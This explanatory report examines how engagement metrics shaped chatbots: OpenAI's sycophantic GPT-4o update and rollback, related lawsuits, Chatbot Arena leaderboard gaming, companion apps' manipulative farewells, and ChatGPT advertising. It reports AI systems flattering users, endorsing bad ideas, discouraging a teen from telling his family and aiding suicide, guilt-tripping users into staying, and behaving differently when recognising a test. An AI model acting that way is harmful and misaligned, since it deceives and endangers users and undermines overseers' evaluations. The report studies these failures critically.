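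Suppose, for example, that the old training scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward shifts the scores 6 points towards flattery, and a change to memory shifts them another 5. The frank answer stays ahead when each change is tested separately, but the two changes together put the flattering answer ahead by 1 point. As with the mediocre poem earlier, training can turn this slight advantage into a habit.

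### From HH to the rollback

Engineers narrowed the many candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed that the users in its test seemed to like the model. In its review, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things such tests track, but gave no result for return visits.

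Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge its manner. A team member told the *Times* that HH had felt off, that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's version is milder. The company acknowledged in its review that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but said they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the people who decided to release the model. If it did, they released the model knowing about the specific fault.

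OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying behaviour by the model, including fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives along with the user's messages. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

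### Why the numbers won

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it measured | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared questions | Sycophancy, because the questions weren't broad or deep enough |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | A well-meaning user whose bad idea the model praises |
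| Small A/B test | Thumbs, choices between answers, and usage | Whether the answers people liked were honest or good for them |
| Vibe check | Experts' impressions of the model in conversation | How common or serious the problem was |

None of these tested for sycophancy, although the risk was well known. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test by 2022. As Fortune pointed out at the time, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process.

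The A/B test counted thumbs-ups, which training had also rewarded, so its favorable result was not independent evidence that the new training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well at both. The test was also small, so it could easily have missed harms that affect few people.

OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and has since called that the wrong decision. In a 2025 commentary on OpenAI's review, the software developer Simon Willison said he thought the company's biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

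OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite its testers' objections is easier to condemn in hindsight. Technology companies learned to trust A/B tests because their experts kept guessing wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had objected to updates that turned out to be harmless. The testers had no figure to set against the favourable metrics, and OpenAI had no formal rule that an objection to a model's personality could stop a launch.

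The experts at Microsoft and Google had guessed wrong about whether a change would raise a metric, whereas Model Behavior objected that users might like HH for bad reasons, which would make the metric itself misleading. A favourable result on the same metric could not rule that out. OpenAI could have investigated by giving HH a few hundred terrible plans and mistaken opinions and counting how often its replies endorsed them.

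### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with an earlier update from late March, which staff called GG. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

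If the thumbs reward was new in the April update, as OpenAI's review indicates, it can't have caused GG's sycophancy in March. GPT-4o had also learned from users in another way. ChatGPT regularly showed people two answers and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT made millions of these comparisons a day, and that staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. According to ziyunli's notes on the *Journal* article, this training was responsible for much of GPT-4o's popularity, but early versions heavily trained this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The reporting doesn't show that LUPO made GG flatter people.

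GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Its responses validated users less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation.

### New rules for releases

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish each update's known limitations.

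These changes address the main failure, because testers' doubts can now count against a launch even when no metric supports them. But OpenAI did not specify who would decide or how strong an objection would need to be. The rule will be hardest to follow when a popular update makes testers uneasy and a competitor is catching up.

OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it will not help when users remain fond of a flattering model. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o altogether, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. One user wrote that any model could say "I love you", but that only GPT-4o had made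 them feel it. A survey of long-term satisfaction would probably count that user as a success.

### "Healthy engagement" and two memos

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and isn't trying to hold people's attention. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that it also paid attention to whether they returned. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong later gave the *Times* the same reason for tracking return visits, that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

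This argument has some merit, because return visits are usually a better proxy for value than time spent, as the Kleinberg model suggests. But if the four employees are right, return visits were also one of the measures on which HH did best. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In its month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but it was a poor indicator of well-being.

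In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set several goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

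That target is compatible with the August statement, which had kept return visits as a measure. A company can also attract more users by making its product faster or more accurate. Turley's diagnosis makes the memo troubling, because some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, and part of what they missed was the validation that OpenAI had reduced for safety. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Users could soon choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

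On 1 December Altman followed with a "code red" memo. Its priorities were speed, reliability and personalization, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. It also reports that the memo referred to user signals, and it compares these to the head-to-head choices used in training GPT-4o.

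Seven months after OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for a sycophantic model, its chief executive again drew attention to such feedback. The company had since promised tests for sycophancy and could combine user signals with other rewards, so it did not necessarily repeat its mistake. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the code red to Fortune (2025) as an ordinary way to make a busy company focus.

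The memo also postponed OpenAI's work on advertising. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, and most people used it for free. Even without ads, OpenAI had enough reason to want more users, because it was competing with Google and needed to justify its $500 billion valuation.

### Mental health crises and lawsuits

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The figure doesn't show how common such crises are, because reporters can find only some of the cases, and it doesn't show how many would have happened without the chatbot. HH also can't be mostly to blame, because it was the default for only a few days, and people were already sending Altman puzzling emails about their extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT in March, before HH was released.

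Adam Raine, a California teenager, also began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical help with suicide. He died in April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence on 26 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The same day, OpenAI published planned improvements to its safeguards and acknowledged that the existing ones could "degrade" in long conversations.

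Seven more suits followed in November 2025, as Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reported. In a brief included with the court's order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it, citing its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy and persistence in keeping conversations going. In February 2026 the court agreed to handle 12 cases together, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported this and Raine's father opposed it.

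The number of cases has kept growing. In July 2026 there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

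On 14 October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, also sued in October. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say the suit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximize engagement.

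Some legal claims have little to do with engagement, because they allege errors that a model with no tendency to flatter could also make. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that the chatbot gave their daughter a schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive.

None of these cases had a known verdict by early December 2026. OpenAI's review supports part of the plaintiffs' argument, because the company has admitted releasing a model based on users' approval after testers had raised doubts. This admission does not show that OpenAI intended to make people dependent, or that the design caused a particular death. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to search terabytes of OpenAI's records, which could show what its staff knew about HH and how much weight they gave to return visits.

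## Leaderboards built on user votes

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update privately on its own users. Developers can also learn which models people prefer from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots without knowing who made them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026.

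### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor types any request and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses which two models appear, so nobody can keep requesting a favourite.

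*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of that name turns votes into a ranking. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use, to the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51%, so models a few places apart can be almost level.

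Search engines use a similar method called interleaving. Software merges two rankings into one page of results, using coin tosses to decide which ranking supplies a result first, and counts the clicks on each ranking's results. Because each person effectively compares both options, differences between people matter less. Netflix's engineers reported in 2017 that interleaving needed less than a hundredth as many subscribers as their most sensitive A/B measure.

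| | Chatbot Arena | A/B test | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is randomized | Which two models answer | Which version each user gets | Which ranking supplies each result |
| Who takes part | People who came to try chatbots | The product's ordinary users | People searching for something |
| What they can judge | Which of two answers looks better | One version, possibly over weeks | Which title and summary look worth a click |
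| What the test records | A deliberate vote | Behaviour, including return visits | Clicks |

Arena's voters know they are judging, so a vote shows their preference more clearly than a click does. But they vote without having to act on the answer. Someone who asks for a diet plan, for example, votes before trying it. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, which covered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, conversations averaged only 1.3 turns.

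### What voters miss

To check visitors' votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and each of two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up the facts. Visitors agreed with individual students 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

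These errors made the better model's lead look smaller. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of visitors' votes against Llama-2-13B, but 87–89% of the students' votes. Visitors still preferred the better model, which is reassuring for comparisons between models of very different quality. But the manner of the answers can decide the result when two models are about equally accurate.

Arena's voters also slightly favoured agreeable answers in the data that Meta's researchers analysed. GG, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later restored, reached second place on the leaderboard in March 2025. GG was also better at maths and coding, so its rank doesn't prove that flattery won votes, but nobody could tell from the ranking that the model was sycophantic.

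Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold text and lists. In August 2024 Arena's team published a correction that added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 60% of votes because it writes longer answers. The ordinary formula scores it 70 points higher. The corrected formula attributes the extra votes to length and gives both models the same score.

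Length affected votes much more than formatting did. After the correction for both, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the team made this correction the default and published another for emoji and positive tone. Such corrections can go too far, because a long answer sometimes wins by covering something the short one left out. They also adjust only for what the team has thought to measure, and agreement with a user's mistaken belief is harder to measure than bold type.

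### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had optimized for conversation and hadn't released. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard a few days later, it ranked about 32nd.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and updated its rules. Meta said it routinely experimented with custom versions, and it denied training on test questions.

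The two versions shared a name and a maker, so a difference of thirty places suggests that tuning for voters can be very effective. Meta didn't publish exactly what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from tone, length or real improvements in the answers.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested many more versions on the site before the launch. They collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google, although models can misidentify their maker. A company could test several versions and publish only the best score. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

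Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company that can hide the lower score can still publish the higher one. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the highest-scoring copy would land about 20 points above its true score on average.

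The boost from this kind of luck shrinks as new votes come in. LMArena estimated that it was only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would fall towards zero.

Companies also test versions that really differ, and the advantage of picking the best one may not fade. Two variants of a larger Cohere model, both final candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The margins of error just overlapped, so some of this gap may be luck too. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points. LMArena, responding to a claim of more than 100 points, objected that such gains depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. One of the paper's summaries still gives a figure of about 100.

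LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is the most important disagreement, because it depends on whether the model voters prefer is the best one. If voters reward flattery, private testing helps a company find the model that flatters most effectively, and thousands of new votes will confirm the choice.

Developers who test models on the site also receive data from it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. To measure how much the data helped, they trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of it and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

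| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena's data more than doubled a model's win rate on a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, without improving its general knowledge. LMArena replied that this test isn't Chatbot Arena, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. It does show that a model can learn this style of question and answer. A developer might reasonably want that, since people ask chatbots such questions.

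LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew they could run such tests.

The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company could test privately, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena promised only that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but a company can still search privately for the version that voters like most.

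### Contests before Chatbot Arena

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces competitive benchmarks to DARPA, the US defence research agency, where managers had sometimes judged a project by how nervous its presenter looked. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in which programs would transcribe recordings that were new to them. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

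A statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University at the first contest in 1987. The statistical program won easily the next year. Counting correct words was a crude test, but the results settled a dispute that people had not been able to settle by arguing.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks then reorganized the field around predictive accuracy. Researchers no longer had to agree on a theory of intelligence, because they could compare scores. But other qualities, such as being easy to explain or needing little data, counted for less. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the safest way to publish was to enlarge the current winner, and work on other methods stagnated. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* is more favourable, calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning"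 because putting the test questions online should have ruined them but didn't.

The Netflix Prize brought this tradition to recommender systems. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million star ratings by 480,000 customers. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict hidden ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch, whose typical error was about 0.95 stars. The target was therefore about 0.86. Teams could see their scores on half of the hidden ratings, but Netflix chose the winner using the other half, which would expose a team that had merely adapted to the public leaderboard.

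The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. Netflix never used the full blend. Its engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but even those it had to rebuild to handle more than five billion ratings and a constant supply of new ones.

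Netflix's business had also changed. A customer who ordered a DVD might watch it days later, and a star rating was one of the few clues to whether they had liked it. With streaming, Netflix could see what people started, finished or abandoned. Predicting star ratings accurately, which the contest had rewarded, became less important, and the company increasingly wanted to know what people would watch.

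Chatbot Arena draws mostly on academic work. Its first version used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Chiang and colleagues compare it in spirit to DynaBench, an earlier academic project that used live human testers, and they place their ranking problem in research on "learning to rank", a field that search engines helped to develop. These links show a shared statistical literature, but they don't show that Chatbot Arena took its methods from advertising. It resembles advertising in that a model's score depends on pleasing the people who vote.

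### Arena as a business

Arena now makes money from these preferences. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, and annualized revenue from these sales had reached $100 million by June 2026. Constantin also reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, nearly twice its January valuation.

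Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences, because Arena sells users' preferences back to AI labs. The comparison fits the business well but doesn't explain where Arena's method came from. Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks, so it has a reason to keep them happy. It also has a strong reason to keep the ranking credible, since customers wouldn't pay for scores that nobody believed.

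Research noted by The Next Web (2026) suggests that leaderboards built on user votes can favour superficially appealing answers over correct ones. As part of its response, Arena launched an Alignment Index in October, which tests whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

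### Votes and checkable answers

For alignment, the main weakness of a vote is that it records how good an answer seems when someone reads it. Voters can readily judge whether a model understood them or wrote a funny limerick, but they have trouble noticing false claims they already believe. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledged that their study overlooked safety. A developer who selects models by votes therefore needs another way to catch confident errors and answers that wrongly agree with the user.

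Tests with known answers can expose a model that accepts a false premise, however pleasant its answers are. Arena itself published results from BullshitBench, which gives models questions based on false premises and records whether they object. Across more than 80 models, the share of questions a model clearly objected to ranged from 2% to 91%.

But developers can game checkable tests too. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software bugs to fix and runs the code to check each repair. Reiter (2025) described how Alejandro Cuadron ran it on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accused OpenAI of adjusting the test to make o1 look better, but said the changes might be defensible. Test questions can also leak into training data, which was one reason for building Chatbot Arena around new questions from visitors.

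A model may also behave differently once it recognizes a test, as Arena warned when it announced its October funding. Private questions make leaks less likely, and realistic tasks make a test harder to recognize, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work.

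## Retention targets and advertising in chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot has commercial reasons to want people to return, because subscribers who lose interest cancel and people who stay away don't see ads. Companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or a partner, depend heavily on return visits because their users have no task to finish. Some of these apps make it awkward for users to leave.

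### Companion apps and goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, so the app can detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

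To see how popular apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers held 200 conversations on each of six. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent the goodbye. PolyBuzz's chatbots replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. Flourish, a well-being app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, but the figure for all six apps is 31%. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot acted out holding the user back or implied that they needed its permission to go.

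De Freitas and colleagues took the contrast with Flourish as a sign that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. One app is weak evidence for that, and the audit can't show that any company trained its chatbots to try to keep users from leaving. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may plead with users to stay simply because jealous lovers in that fiction do.

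The next experiment tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 adults had to send a goodbye. Jessie then gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
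| Has one more thing to say first | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Promising one more thing worked by making people curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to reply. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. The person repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and was being polite in 43%. All of these replies would count as engagement if it were measured from message logs.

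In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that tested these replies for their effect on return visits would therefore probably drop the ones in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, but it might well keep the ones that provoke curiosity, which kept people chatting longest. The experiments used short chats with unfamiliar chatbots, so they don't show how these tactics affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

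### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional attachment to ChatGPT in March 2025. In one, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to search about three million conversations for emotional content. Such content was rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for much of it. Those users were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

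The other study was the month-long trial with 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones.

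The link between heavy use and loneliness is weaker evidence than those randomized comparisons, because participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

### Chatbots that write first

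An app can also bring people back by sending them a message. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a Meta project to train customizable chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations. According to the documents, one aim was to improve retention. Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages and said a chatbot could send one only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another.

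These limits prevent the worst pestering, but the messages still make return visits harder to interpret. Suppose 40 of every 100 users normally come back within a week, and a follow-up message brings back another 10. Retention rises by a quarter, though the chatbot's answers are no better. OpenAI's argument that people return because ChatGPT is useful applies best to people who come back without a follow-up message.

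Personal agents take this further, because they work while the user is away. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the user's connected accounts without being asked each time. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Meta's Muse competes with them. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported.

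Opening an account is weak evidence of regular use. Visits are also a poor measure of an agent, since a good agent might save its owner from opening the app. A better measure would be the share of the agent's actions that the owner later reversed or complained about.

### How an ad gets into ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Only adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans see them. OpenAI withholds ads from accounts whose owners say they are under 18 or whose behaviour suggests it. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

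When OpenAI launched ads, it also ruled them out near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The boundary is hard to draw, because someone asking for low-calorie recipes may be planning dinner or may have an eating disorder.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how software looks for a matching ad if the conversation qualifies. The system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then uses both to find possible ads. A language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. Further checks cover each ad's relevance and likely engagement, the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's policies. An auction then sets the placement and price, and a last check can block an unsuitable ad. The ad appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a neutral introduction written by another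 model.

OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" in its guide for advertisers. The guide gives no formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score, much as search engines multiply bids by predicted click rates. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to start running. A sports shop bids $5 per click and its ad has a relevance score of 0.4, so its total is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. A shoemaker bids $3 with a score of 0.8, for a total of 2.4, and wins. It pays $2.50 per click, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the shop's total of 2.0. If the shop raised its bid to $6.50, its total would be 2.6 and the less relevant ad would win.

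When it launched ads, OpenAI told users that if several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant ad first. In the same announcement, it reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying. Writing the day after the launch in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) called that clause a "wide open hole" and compared the modest first ads to the early ones at Google and Facebook.

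Advertisers can now choose views, clicks or conversions as their goal. They bid for views at a price per thousand times the ad appears. OpenAI suggests a maximum bid of $3–5 per click for those who choose clicks. For conversions, the system targets people likely to take a further step, such as a purchase, though under one common option the advertiser still pays per click.

The system chooses an ad based on the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about suitable topics. If the user has personalization switched on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory and earlier reactions to ads. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*, advertisers can upload lists of customers' email addresses to define an audience. They can also install software that reports what people did after an ad, such as buying something or signing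 up.

### From a test to $1 billion a year

In March 2026, less than seven weeks after launching ads, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It gave no figures. Google's studies of how people learn to ignore ads took about three months each, so OpenAI's early result can't rule out a slow loss of trust.

The business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. By then, most campaigns bid for clicks or outcomes rather than views. The ads had reached 89 countries by late October, according to EconoTimes.

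An annualized rate projects revenue from a short period over a full year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, traced the $1 billion figure to monthly revenue of about $83 million. EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* reported that OpenAI was projecting $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if every month since the launch had matched August, OpenAI would have earned less than $600 million from ads by the end of August. To reach the 2026 target, it would then need more than $475 million a month for the rest of the year, nearly six times August's rate.

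The 2030 target implies a much bigger change. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in October. At that size, $100 billion would be about $83 a year per person, compared with roughly $1 at the August rate. OpenAI could close some of the gap by attracting more users, but the rest would have to come from more ads or more valuable ones.

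In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that businesses pay for and people can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI's October post introduced picture ads, which would first appear while ChatGPT was generating an image. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software places ads across the web.

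OpenAI has also published encouraging results from advertisers. In one, reported in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer attributed to ChatGPT than for those from its usual search ads. Attribution credits an ad with a sale that follows it, but some of those customers might have joined anyway. OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare regions with and without ads, which would better show how many customers joined because of the ads.

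### The dispute over incentives

OpenAI says that ads pay for free access to ChatGPT and do not influence its answers. In 2024 its CEO, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" as a business model, less than two years before they appeared in ChatGPT.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company introduced the ads and explained why in *The New York Times*. She thought the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's rules, but expected a growing ad business to give the company strong reasons to override them later, as she believed had happened at Facebook. She also pointed out that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs because they believed it had no hidden motive.

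Hitzig's prediction concerns later versions, so good behaviour by OpenAI in the first year would not refute it. Since February, OpenAI has added customer lists, conversion targets and sponsored chatbots, but it has not withdrawn its promise about answers.

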